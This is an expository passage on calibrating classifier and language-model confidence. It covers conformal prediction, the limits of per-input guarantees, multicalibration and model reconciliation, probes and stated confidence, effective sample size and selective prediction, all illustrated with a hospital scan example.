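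## How narrow a group a guarantee can cover

A hospital that fits a separate recalibration map for each scanner could also divide patients by age, ward and symptoms. Each division makes the group more similar to the patient in question but leaves fewer labelled cases to learn from. If the true success rate is 0.67, the standard error of a group's success rate (the standard deviation of the measured rate) is about 0.02 with 450 cases and about 0.11 with 20, by the same formula as for a test set. Halving 1,350 flags six times leaves groups of about 21.

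Telling two groups apart takes more data than measuring one. Suppose 67% of flags are correct in one group and 57% in another. With 190 labelled flags in each, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so the hospital has only an even chance of measuring a gap of two standard errors or more. It could easily conclude that the groups are alike.

Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the scanner is portable and whether the patient is under thirty, define 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. With 10,000 labelled scans, at least 99% of these combinations would have no scans. But if the hospital looks at one feature at a time, they define only forty groups, most of which will probably contain hundreds or thousands of scans.

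### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of candidate labels and guarantees how often such sets contain the true one. This frequency is the coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. For a classifier with the labels "normal", "benign" and "malignant", it can work like this:

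1. Train the classifier on one part of the data and keep *n* labelled scans for calibration.
2. For each calibration scan, compute how badly the true label fits, for example as 1 minus the score that the classifier gave it.
3. Sort these values. For a coverage of 1 − α, the cut-off is the value at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new scan, put every label in the set whose value is at or below the cut-off.

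With 999 calibration scans and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest value. If that value is 0.75, the set contains every label that scores at least 0.25. A scan with scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gets the set "normal or benign", and one with scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gets "normal" alone.

The guarantee requires only that the new scan and the calibration scans are exchangeable. The value for the new scan's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even for a very bad classifier, though its sets will be large, and even for tiny calibration sets. With eight calibration scans, the cut-off would be the ninth-lowest value, which doesn't exist, so every label goes into every set.

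The 90% is an average over all the patients who might come in. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose statements have 95% coverage overall but 0% for patients under 25. This can happen if 4% of patients are under 25 and the rest have 99% coverage. Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, show that searching for narrow limits can produce this pattern. In their example, each person has a feature *x* between 0 and 1, and an outcome equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *x*. The lowest upper limits with 90% coverage overall cover everyone with *x* up to 0.9 and nobody above it.

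Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that guarantees coverage separately for each true label. It compares a candidate label only with calibration scans that truly have that label. The hospital could then guarantee that "malignant" appears in the sets of at least 90% of malignant scans. Like sensitivity, this figure doesn't measure how often a set containing only "malignant" is right, which depends on the base rate. With fewer than nine malignant scans in the calibration set, "malignant" would go into every set.

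### Why the guarantee can't hold for each scan

A radiologist would prefer 90% coverage for the exact scan in front of her. If scans could take only a few distinct values, the hospital could provide this by computing a separate cut-off for each value. But no two real scans are identical, and a theorem rules out any useful guarantee in that case. Suppose a procedure guarantees coverage of 1 − α at every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Then, for any distribution in which no single input has positive probability, each label *y* must be in the set for each input *x* with probability at least 1 − α, even if *y* is plainly wrong.

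With three labels and a target of 90%, the sets must therefore contain at least 2.7 labels on average. A procedure that ignores the data, returning all three labels nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise, also meets the target with an average of 2.7 labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues present a proof that starts with an obviously normal scan and the label "malignant". They then consider a second hospital that matches the first, except that one time in a billion this exact scan turns up with a malignant tumour. The scan has probability zero in the first hospital, so whenever it appears in the second, the tumour is there. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including the second hospital's, so a procedure trained on that hospital's data must include "malignant" for this scan at least 90% of the time.

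But the procedure can't distinguish the two hospitals' data unless the special scan appears, and a sample of 10,000 scans from the second hospital has at most a one in 100,000 chance of containing it. The procedure must therefore behave almost identically in the first hospital, and include "malignant" at least 89.999% of the time. Because the special scan can be as rare as we like, the minimum for the first hospital is 90%.

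The theorem shows that the mere possibility of such exceptions forces the procedure to give uninformative sets even for ordinary data, where none occur. A procedure can still have about 90% coverage at nearly every scan in a particular hospital, but nobody can guarantee this without assuming something about the data.

### Every group above a certain size

A weaker demand is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. This would rule out a doctor who fails a large group, but still allow failures in rare ones. A crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Failures are then at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell within a group making up 10% of patients, that group would still have 95% coverage.

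Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better. Their result covers numerical outcomes, such as a fall in blood pressure, where the prediction is an interval instead of a set of labels. If no exact patient record is expected to occur twice, any method that meets the demand whatever the data distribution must give intervals at least as long, on average, as the shortest that the crude approach or a randomized variant of it could give.

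The difficulty comes from the words "every group". In a huge pool of patients who each have a unique record, a list of records alone can define a group that contains exactly the patients with the most extreme outcomes. The intervals must be very wide to cover 95% of that group. Similarly, the hospital's 550 errors make up 5.5% of its scans, and a group consisting of those scans has no correct outputs. Dutant and Olsson used the same trick against Beebe's rule, under which the set of incorrect outputs counted as a type.

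Patients have little reason to care about a group that someone assembled from the failures. Two obvious ways to exclude such groups are to assume that similar cases have similar chances and to list the groups in advance.

### If similar cases have similar chances

Liu and colleagues take the first way, again for numerical outcomes. For each individual input, they use past cases within a certain distance of it to estimate the value that the prediction error stays below with, say, 90% probability. Their main assumption is that this value differs between two inputs by at most *L* times the distance between them. As the data grow, the estimate approaches the correct value for each individual input.

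This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because Liu and colleagues make an assumption about the data and bound the average squared error instead of guaranteeing coverage at every input. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/(*d* + 2)), where *d* is the number of features, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate under their assumption. Halving the typical error takes 2^(*d* + 2) times as much data, which is 8 times as much with one feature, 4,096 times with ten, and more than four million times with twenty.

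Training a model to predict the outcome and then studying only its errors reduces the problem somewhat, because the errors tend to vary less from one input to another. This still assumes that nearby inputs have similar chances of a correct output, which is doubtful for images if we measure distance by pixels. A tiny change to an image can sharply lower that chance, as when a classifier labeled a slightly altered picture of a school bus an "ostrich".

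Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, use neighbours to judge a classifier's confidence. To find the local calibration error of an output, they take past outputs from the same confidence bin and give more weight to the similar ones:

LCE = |Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)| / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ.

Here *c*ᵢ is the confidence of past output *i*, *a*ᵢ is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if not, and the weight *w*ᵢ falls with distance from the new item. The bandwidth sets how fast it falls. If the bandwidth is very large, all outputs in the bin count equally and the result is the bin's ordinary calibration error, and if it is very small, only the nearest output counts. Luo and colleagues plotted the largest local error against the bandwidth and chose a value between these extremes.

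The recalibration method LoRe replaces the confidence with the weighted success rate Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ. Suppose five past flags have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first, fourth and fifth were correct. The plain success rate is 60%, but the weighted rate is 1.1/2.4, or 46%, because two of the three most similar flags were wrong. The weighting makes the estimate less precise, as if it came from about 3.3 equally weighted flags instead of five.

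In the best-calibrated confidence bin on ImageNet photographs, average confidence was within 0.6 points of accuracy, but the average local error was 4.1 points. Some of that local error is probably chance, since each local error is calculated from few cases and can't be negative. But the errors also clustered among similar images, which suggests real differences that cancelled out over the whole bin.

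Luo and colleagues then tested whether LoRe helps groups it has no information about. One task was to predict hair colour in photographs of faces, grouped by hair type. The largest calibration error in any confidence bin of any group was 0.407 before recalibration, 0.218 after histogram binning, and 0.165 after LoRe. Across four such tasks, LoRe halved this worst error on average, and reduced it by 24% compared with the next best method that uses only scores. Two of the tasks had test sets of only 500 and 1,000 cases, so small bins may account for much of the worst errors there.

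Luo and colleagues measured similarity between images using the features of another neural network, and they point out that the local calibration error is only as good as these features.

### Groups listed in advance

The other way to exclude groups made up of failures is to list the groups in advance. If they don't overlap, conformal prediction needs only a separate cut-off for each. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a cut-off for every listed group that contains the new case and use the largest. Suppose the cut-off is 0.75 for patients under thirty and 0.85 for the portable scanner. A patient under thirty on the portable scanner gets 0.85, so her prediction set is large enough for both groups. The guarantee holds for each listed group above a minimum size, but it doesn't cover the overlap between groups unless that is also listed.

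The list of groups can be infinite if it isn't too flexible. Barber and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the listed groups can pick out every possible subset. One natural list contains every "ball", the set of all cases within some distance of some point. With *d* features, its VC dimension is *d* + 1. A useful guarantee is possible if the VC dimension is far below the number of cases in the smallest group. But for lists like this one, if the VC dimension is at least 2*n* + 2, a guarantee for all exchangeable data is again no better than the crude method. With *n* = 10,000 cases, that happens at 20,001 features, and an image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels. A hospital that wants a guarantee for groups of similar images therefore has to describe each image with far fewer features than it has pixels.

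Multicalibration applies the idea of a list to scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in research on fairness. A score is multicalibrated for a list of groups if it is calibrated within all of them at once. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define it with a tolerance α. For every listed group and every range of scores,

|E[*h* × *g* × (*Y* − *S*)]| ≤ α*τ*,

where *h* is 1 for scans in the group, *g* is 1 for scores in the range, both are otherwise 0, and *τ* sets the scale for the group.

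The choice of scale matters a great deal for small groups. The label forecaster gave 0.667 to every flag, which was 0.4 too high for flags from scanner B. These flags are 4.5% of all scans, so the left-hand side is 0.045 × 0.4 = 0.018. If *τ* is 1 for every group, as is common, these scores pass at a tolerance of 0.02 despite an error of 40 percentage points. Tax and colleagues choose *τ* to measure the error in standard deviations. The scores imply 300 correct flags from scanner B, but only 120 were correct, a gap of 18 standard deviations. For the twenty flags from patients under thirty on the portable scanner, the same score would imply about 13 correct flags. If twelve were correct, the gap would be 0.6 standard deviations, which is no evidence of an error.

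### The correction loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method for achieving multicalibration is simple:

1. Look for a listed group in which the average score differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance.
2. Shift all the scores in that group by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

Shifting the flags from scanner B down by 0.4 lowers the Brier score by 0.045 × 0.4² = 0.0072. Shifting those from scanner A up by 0.2 lowers it by another 0.0036. The total, 0.0108, equals the grouping loss from ignoring the scanner.

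The loop eventually ends, even though a correction in one group can spoil a correction in an overlapping group, because every correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. If each group contains at least 1% of the scans and the tolerance is five points, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The label forecaster starts with a score of 0.040, so the loop can make at most 1,600 corrections.

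The number of labelled cases that the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group gets rarer. Going from forty groups to a million multiplies the logarithm by less than four. But if each of those million groups contains about one scan in a million, the hospital could not realistically collect enough labelled cases to measure them. The method can therefore cover many groups as long as each one is reasonably common.

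The loop also produces scores for combinations of groups that are not on the list. If the flags from the portable scanner and those for patients under thirty all start at 0.667 and the loop corrects the two groups in turn, the scores of the twenty flags in both groups settle near 0.53. The groups' success rates of 80% and 40% don't determine the success rate among those twenty flags, so multicalibration for the two groups doesn't guarantee that 0.53 is accurate. The loop could have settled on a different score if the starting scores had been different.

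### Multicalibration in use at Meta

Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, give three reasons why companies have rarely used multicalibration. Someone has to define the groups, the methods are slow when there are many groups, and they can make predictions worse. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the classifier's score as another feature, so they can find regions such as "patients under thirty with scores above 0.6". The corrected scores may be wrong in new regions, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new scores as input.

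Two safeguards keep the trees from learning chance patterns in the data. First, MCGrad checks the log loss on separate cases after each round and stops once the loss rises. If the first round raises it, MCGrad keeps the original scores. The second safeguard sets a minimum size for each region, counting each case as *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is its score. By this count, 100 cases with scores of 0.01 weigh about as much as four with scores of 0.5. Without this minimum, a tree could find a region of low scores that happens to contain no positive cases and push its scores towards zero.

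Meta runs MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it improved log loss for 88.7%, expected calibration error for 86.0%, and a measure of how well scores rank the cases for 76.7%. Unlike Platt scaling, MCGrad can improve the ranking, because it uses the features.

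These are Meta's own figures, and they count how many models improved, not by how much. They are also averages over all cases, so they show that multicalibration can improve a model overall, but not how accurate its scores are for the rarest groups. Meta has far more data than a hospital with 1,350 labelled flags, so the hospital might do better with a short list of large groups and the simple loop.

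### When two models disagree

Suppose the hospital has two models that are both consistent with every group on its list but give many scans quite different scores. The hospital can treat the scans on which the models disagree as a new group and test both models on it. Without that test, it would seem to have no grounds for preferring either model, much as the court had no grounds for choosing between Alfred's reference classes.

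Suppose the two models' scores differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of the scans. These scans fall into two groups, according to which model gives the higher score, and at least one group contains a share of ε/2 or more of all the scans. Within that group, the models' average scores differ by more than ε, so whatever the observed frequency is, it must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of those averages. The data therefore show that at least one model is wrong about this group.

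Suppose that on 600 of 10,000 scans, the first model's average score is 0.70 and the second's is 0.40. If specialists find that half of these scans are abnormal, the first model is 20 points too high and the second is 10 points too low. With 600 scans, the standard error is about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The hospital can shift both models' scores on these scans to match the observed frequency, which improves both Brier scores.

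A procedure called Reconcile repeats this until the two models differ by more than ε on at most a fraction ε of cases. It must stop for the same reason the correction loop does. The amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the models' complexity or how many features they use.

A published illustration gives about 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases for two models to agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, if each starts with a squared error of at most 0.1. These figures come from the formulas *E*/ε³ and √*E* × ln(1/δ)/ε^3.5, where *E* is the initial squared error, ε is 0.05 and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are only rough guides. Each round is guaranteed to lower one model's squared error by only ε³/8, and the two models' errors start at a total of up to 0.2, so the argument allows as many as 12,800 rounds.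 The figure of 34,000 also assumes a careful method for reusing the same data, and the corresponding formula for fresh cases in every round gives about 960,000.

### What agreement is worth to one patient

Dawid's forecasters, who shared the same information, were guaranteed to agree only over an infinite sequence of cases. Reconcile achieves something similar with finite data, even if the two models use different features. A hospital therefore never has to accept two models that disagree about a large share of its patients. If a third model later disagrees with the first two, the hospital can apply the same procedure to it.

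An individual patient gets much less from this, because her case may be among the 5% on which the models still differ, possibly by a lot. The twenty flagged scans of young patients on the portable scanner are only 0.2% of the hospital's total, so two reconciled models could give completely different scores for all of them.

Even if the models agree about this patient, both may be wrong. Two base-rate forecasters that give every scan a 10% chance of being abnormal always agree, so Reconcile would leave them unchanged. Their agreement is no evidence that her chance is 10%, because neither uses any information from her scan. A third model that uses the classifier's flags would expose the error, but only if someone thinks to include it in the comparison. Two sophisticated models trained on the same data could also agree and be wrong, if both missed the same sign of disease.

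The hospital can improve its estimate for such a patient by finding a feature that helps predict whether a flag is correct and labelling more cases like hers. If about 60% of flags like hers are correct, it needs about 380 labelled flags for a margin of error of plus or minus five points. At twenty such flags per 10,000 scans, collecting them would take about 190,000 scans.

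## Estimating the confidence due to one output

To better estimate how likely one flag is to be correct, a hospital needs information that distinguishes correct flags from false alarms. The scanner used and the patient's age help somewhat, but someone had to think of recording them. Researchers also look for such information in the numbers a classifier computes before it outputs a label, the distance between a scan and the training examples, and the labels other models give the same scan.

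A classifier's output can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the training data contained too few similar examples. Suppose half of all smudges of a certain kind turn out to be tumours, and the classifier has learned from thousands of them. A score of 0.5 is then right, and more examples won't improve it. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. If the classifier is instead given a scan that any specialist would call normal at a glance, but that is unlike anything in its training data, the uncertainty is epistemic, or due to ignorance, and a few hundred similar examples would remove it. A radiologist who knows which kind of uncertainty she is facing can order another test for the smudge and read the unfamiliar scan herself.

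### The probability behind the label

A neural network's last layer computes a number *z*, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into scores that add up to 1:

*s*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

With two labels, the score depends only on the gap between the logits, and a gap of 2.94 gives a score of 0.95. A language model also converts logits into probabilities, one for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If a prompt asks for "abnormal" or "normal" and these tokens have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.08, the developer can divide each by their sum to get scores of 0.90 and 0.10.

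*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model trained only to predict text tends to be calibrated. If answers with a confidence of 70% were right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of the favoured answer in all such cases would reduce the log loss, and training should already have made such a simple improvement. In tests on four question sets, these models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Further training to follow instructions and letting a model reason step by step before answering each broke the calibration. These results don't show how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

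The argument covers only material like the training data, so the scores should reflect noise much better than a lack of relevant training data. An input with a score near 1 is far from the boundary between two labels, but it may also be far from every training example. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2019) cites earlier work in which classifiers made confident mistakes on inputs far from the boundary. Step-by-step reasoning makes token probabilities unreliable for a different reason. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is very likely to come next, however poor the reasoning was.

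Within a familiar task, the logit gap can still help predict whether the answer for a particular item is correct. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested image-reading models on simple tasks, such as judging which of two patches had the higher contrast. They kept the difference in contrast fixed while varying irrelevant details such as position and background noise. Among these equally difficult images, answers with a larger logit gap were more often correct.

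AUROC measures discrimination, here as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. For Qwen 2.5 7B, ranking the answers by image difficulty gave an AUROC of 0.864, ranking them by the logit gap gave 0.907, and using both gave 0.926. After temperature scaling, the scores were also well calibrated on 2,000 fresh trials per task. When the model got an easy image wrong, the logit gap was usually small, as expected if irrelevant details had only just tipped the answer.

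### Asking the model how sure it is

A user who can't see token probabilities can ask a language model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 100, or as a phrase such as "almost certain" that can be converted into a number. In principle, the answer could reflect both noise and ignorance, but the model generates it like any other text, so it isn't guaranteed to reflect either.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) preregistered its analyses and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct. The gap depends on the mix of questions, because the models were overconfident on logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

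LifeEval, a new test, controls the difficulty of its questions. A model receives a person's sex and the age they have reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, which researchers can rarely observe for a given input.

For guesses within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability only 9.6%. Within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern, which they also find in people, the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. In LifeEval, five models marketed as reasoning models did far better than six ordinary chat models:

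| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The correlation measures how well confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence did this poorly. Its overconfidence rose by 0.996 for every unit of difficulty, close to the 1 that a model would get if it guessed optimally but always stated the same confidence. For DeepSeek-R1, the increase was 0.053.

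Even a correlation of 1 would not reveal differences between people. Two 80-year-old men get the same probability for the same guess, even if one runs marathons and the other is dying.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103. A human volunteer scored 0.105, but a difference of 0.002 over 200 questions is too small to support a ranking. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with a confidence of 25%.

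The benchmark presents the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.827 would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. The model scored better than that, so its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though some of this may have come from recognizing the unknowable questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The score's uncertainty term can't exceed 0.25, so the model's calibration error was at least 0.117, a typical gap of at least 34 percentage points between confidence and success rate. The tie for first place doesn't show which of the two leading models is better calibrated.

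A model's stated confidence can be unreliable on questions that assume something false, because the model may judge its answer by the same mistaken belief that produced it. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to this an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.412 when GPT-4o rated its own claims on a set of such questions. The explanation is plausible but fits the paper's results badly. The average error rate among the answers a user would keep was only 0.2%, which suggests that the model was underconfident.

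### Reading the internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To train one, a developer runs the model on a few thousand questions with known answers and records the activations *h* at one layer and whether each answer was right. The probe is often σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). It can detect noise or ignorance if either affects the activations, but its single score doesn't distinguish them.

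Where a probe reads the activations affects what it can detect. The probe P(IK), in which IK stands for "I know", reads them at the end of the question, before the model answers, while SAPLMA reads them at the end of the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared these and eight other methods on 11 language models. The table shows average results for science questions (SciQ) and questions about often obscure facts (PopQA). Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

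| Method | ECE, SciQ | AUROC, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| P(IK) probe | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Attention score | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The attention score, a summary of the model's attention layers, had the lowest ECE of these methods but the worst discrimination. On PopQA, token probabilities were badly calibrated but ranked the answers well. Recalibration could remove much of their ECE, but it can't make up for the attention score's poor discrimination.

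P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA without using any answers. Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show how this is possible. They gave each question a random chance of being answered correctly, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and used that chance as the confidence in every answer to the question. Although this confidence doesn't depend on the answer, its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. It separates easy questions from hard ones, which raises the AUROC, but it can't help a user choose between two answers to the same question. For example, if "normal" and "abnormal" are the only two labels and a method gives each a confidence of 0.8 for the same scan, at least one of those figures is too high.

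Xia and colleagues therefore tested how confidence responds to wording and meaning. They reworded the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence in answers that kept the same meaning. On the two question sets in the table, the standard deviation was 1 or 2 percentage points for stated confidence, 5 or 6 for token probabilities, and 8 to 11 for SAPLMA. They then sampled several answers to each question and checked whether confidence changed when the meaning did. P(IK) didn't change at all, and stated confidence hardly changed. The small variation in stated confidence when the instructions were reworded is therefore only weak evidence in its favour, since a constant number wouldn't vary either.

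Probes can also fail when the subject changes, because they learn from a particular set of questions. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) trained error detectors on programming, mathematics and medicine, using internal features and token probabilities. Some detectors worked outside the subject they were trained on, but others didn't. Even when a detector trained on one subject worked on another, a detector trained on the second did not necessarily work on the first.

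### Distance from the training data

Virani and colleagues compare a new item directly with the training examples. Their method works like this:

1. Record the activations of every training example at one or more layers of the network.
2. At each layer, find the training examples within a distance ε of the new item and note their labels.
3. If any layer has no such neighbours, report "I don't know".
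4. Otherwise, pool the labels from all layers. Report "I know" if they all match the classifier's label, "I may know" if some match and others don't, and "I don't know" if none match.

Suppose the classifier flags a scan as abnormal. If the scan has twelve neighbours and all are abnormal, the result is "I know". If nine are abnormal and three are normal, the result is "I may know". This method separates the two kinds of uncertainty fairly well, because mixed neighbours suggest noise and having no neighbours suggests ignorance. Always taking the twelve nearest examples would lose this distinction, because every scan has twelve nearest examples, however distant they are.

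The result depends heavily on ε. If ε is tiny, no scan has neighbours and every result is "I don't know", while if it is huge, every neighbourhood contains both labels and every result is "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the ε that gives the most "I know" results on a validation set. In a simulated example, accuracy among those results stayed high over a range of ε values. But the three categories are not probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured until someone counts how often the classifier is right in each category.

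The method works only if distance reflects relevant similarity. *Variational Encoder-based Reliable Classification* (2020) warns that ordinary distance in a network's early layers can be misleading, making the method report "I may know" or "I don't know" too often. In later layers, the dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a model labelled "banana" may lie among real bananas, and the method would then wrongly report "I know".

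### Disagreement among separately trained models

A developer can also train several models for the same task, varying the random starting values, the training sample or the type of model, and compare their scores. If *M* models give a scan the scores *p*₁, …, *p*_M, with an average of *p̄*, then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ) + (1/*M*) Σₘ (*p*ₘ − *p̄*)².

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the models' average uncertainty, which estimates the noise. The second is their disagreement, which is a sign of ignorance. If five models all give a scan a probability of 0.6, the total uncertainty is 0.24, and all of it is noise. If three models give it 1 and two give it 0, the average probability is still 0.6 and the total is still 0.24, but all of it is disagreement.

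Disagreement between models doesn't warn of an error when they all make the same one. If the models all learned from data in which every scan from the portable scanner was abnormal, they may all confidently flag a normal scan from that machine.

Models with nearly the same overall performance can give very different results for the same patient, which is called model multiplicity. Suppose one model uses only the scanner and another only the patient's age. For a flag on a patient under thirty from the portable scanner, the scanner model would give 0.80 and the age model 0.40, and both could be perfectly calibrated. *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* found that algorithms with similar discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness could give the same patient very different risk estimates, and so lead to different treatment.

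The same thing can happen when developers refit one type of model to new data. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* describes simulations with small samples in which the plausible range for an individual's risk often ran from 0 to 1. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* reports that some patients still had ranges almost that wide in a sample of 456 people, although the calibration curves looked quite stable. Calibration curves show only averages, so a curve can stay the same when refitting raises some patients' estimated risks and lowers others'.

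A sample large enough to estimate risk across a population may be too small to estimate it for individuals. For a model of breast cancer recurrence, *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives a usual minimum of 355 participants, but uses 920 when aiming for narrower ranges around individual risks. *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores* found that individual predictions of cardiovascular disease were highly unstable in models built on as many as 10,000 people.

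### How many patients a prediction rests on

Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed a way to express this instability as a number of patients. Imagine estimating a patient's risk from the outcomes of *N* people with exactly the same characteristics. The variance of that estimate would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The effective sample size is the *N* at which this equals the variance of the model's own prediction:

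*N* = *p*(1 − *p*) / Var(*p̂*).

Suppose a model assigns a scan a probability of 0.67, and this prediction varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 when the developer refits the model to comparable data. Then *N* is 0.67 × 0.33 / 0.10², or about 22, so the prediction is about as precise as a frequency measured over 22 similar scans. If the standard deviation were 0.01, *N* would be about 2,200.

For some statistical models, a formula gives the variance of a prediction. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025), Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues extended the method to machine learning. They refitted the model 200 times to simulated outcomes and measured how much each patient's prediction varied. They trained five types of model on 23,034 American heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days, and tested them on 17,796 patients from other countries.

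The models discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.82 or 0.83. Their calibration was similar too, and all slightly underestimated the average risk. But their effective sample sizes were very different. The last column shows what each median implies for a patient with a 7% risk of dying, the average in these data:

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Standard deviation at the median |
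|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 0.5 points |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 | 0.6 points |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 353 | 3 | 1.4 points |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 1.8 points |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 4 | 1 | 13 points |

The random forest result may be partly due to the model's default settings, which the researchers did not tune. Still, a doctor using the model could not have learned from its AUROC that a typical prediction was about as precise as a rate calculated from four patients.

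A larger effective sample size doesn't always mean a better prediction. If a model gives all 23,034 patients the average risk, each prediction has an effective sample size of 23,034 because it uses everyone's data, but a doctor can't use it to distinguish one patient's risk from another's. Effective sample size assumes that the model is correct and reflects only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. If the model omits an important symptom, its prediction for a patient with that symptom can be very stable but badly wrong.

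### Handing uncertain outputs to a person

In selective prediction, the classifier labels the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. The results form a curve of the error rate among the items it labels against the share of items it labels. Machine learning researchers often call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of conformal sets.

Here are some points on the curve for the hospital's 10,000 scans. The "label only" ranking puts clearances above flags, and "label and scanner" also puts flags from scanner A above those from scanner B. The perfect ranking puts every error at the bottom.

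| Share kept | Random order | Label only | Label and scanner | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 95.5% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 86.5% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% |

If the hospital sends specialists the 450 flagged scans from scanner B, 220 errors remain among the 9,550 classifier outputs it keeps. If the specialists get 10% of the 450 scans wrong, they add 45 errors, for a total error rate of 2.65%. Specialists would not see the 100 missed abnormalities even if the hospital sent them every flagged scan, because the classifier cleared the scans that contain them.

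The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so recalibration that preserves this order doesn't change it. Abbasli and colleagues found that Platt scaling lowered the ECE of the language model Llama-3.1 on trivia questions from 0.046 to 0.013 but left the area under its error curve at 0.523. Another method had an ECE of 0.242 but a lower, and therefore better, area of 0.400.

Kumaran and colleagues also had Qwen itself select which answers to keep in the contrast task. After each answer, they told it to withhold the answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Accuracy was 92.2% over all the answers and 99.95% among those it kept. This selection was almost as good as keeping only the answers with the largest logit gaps.

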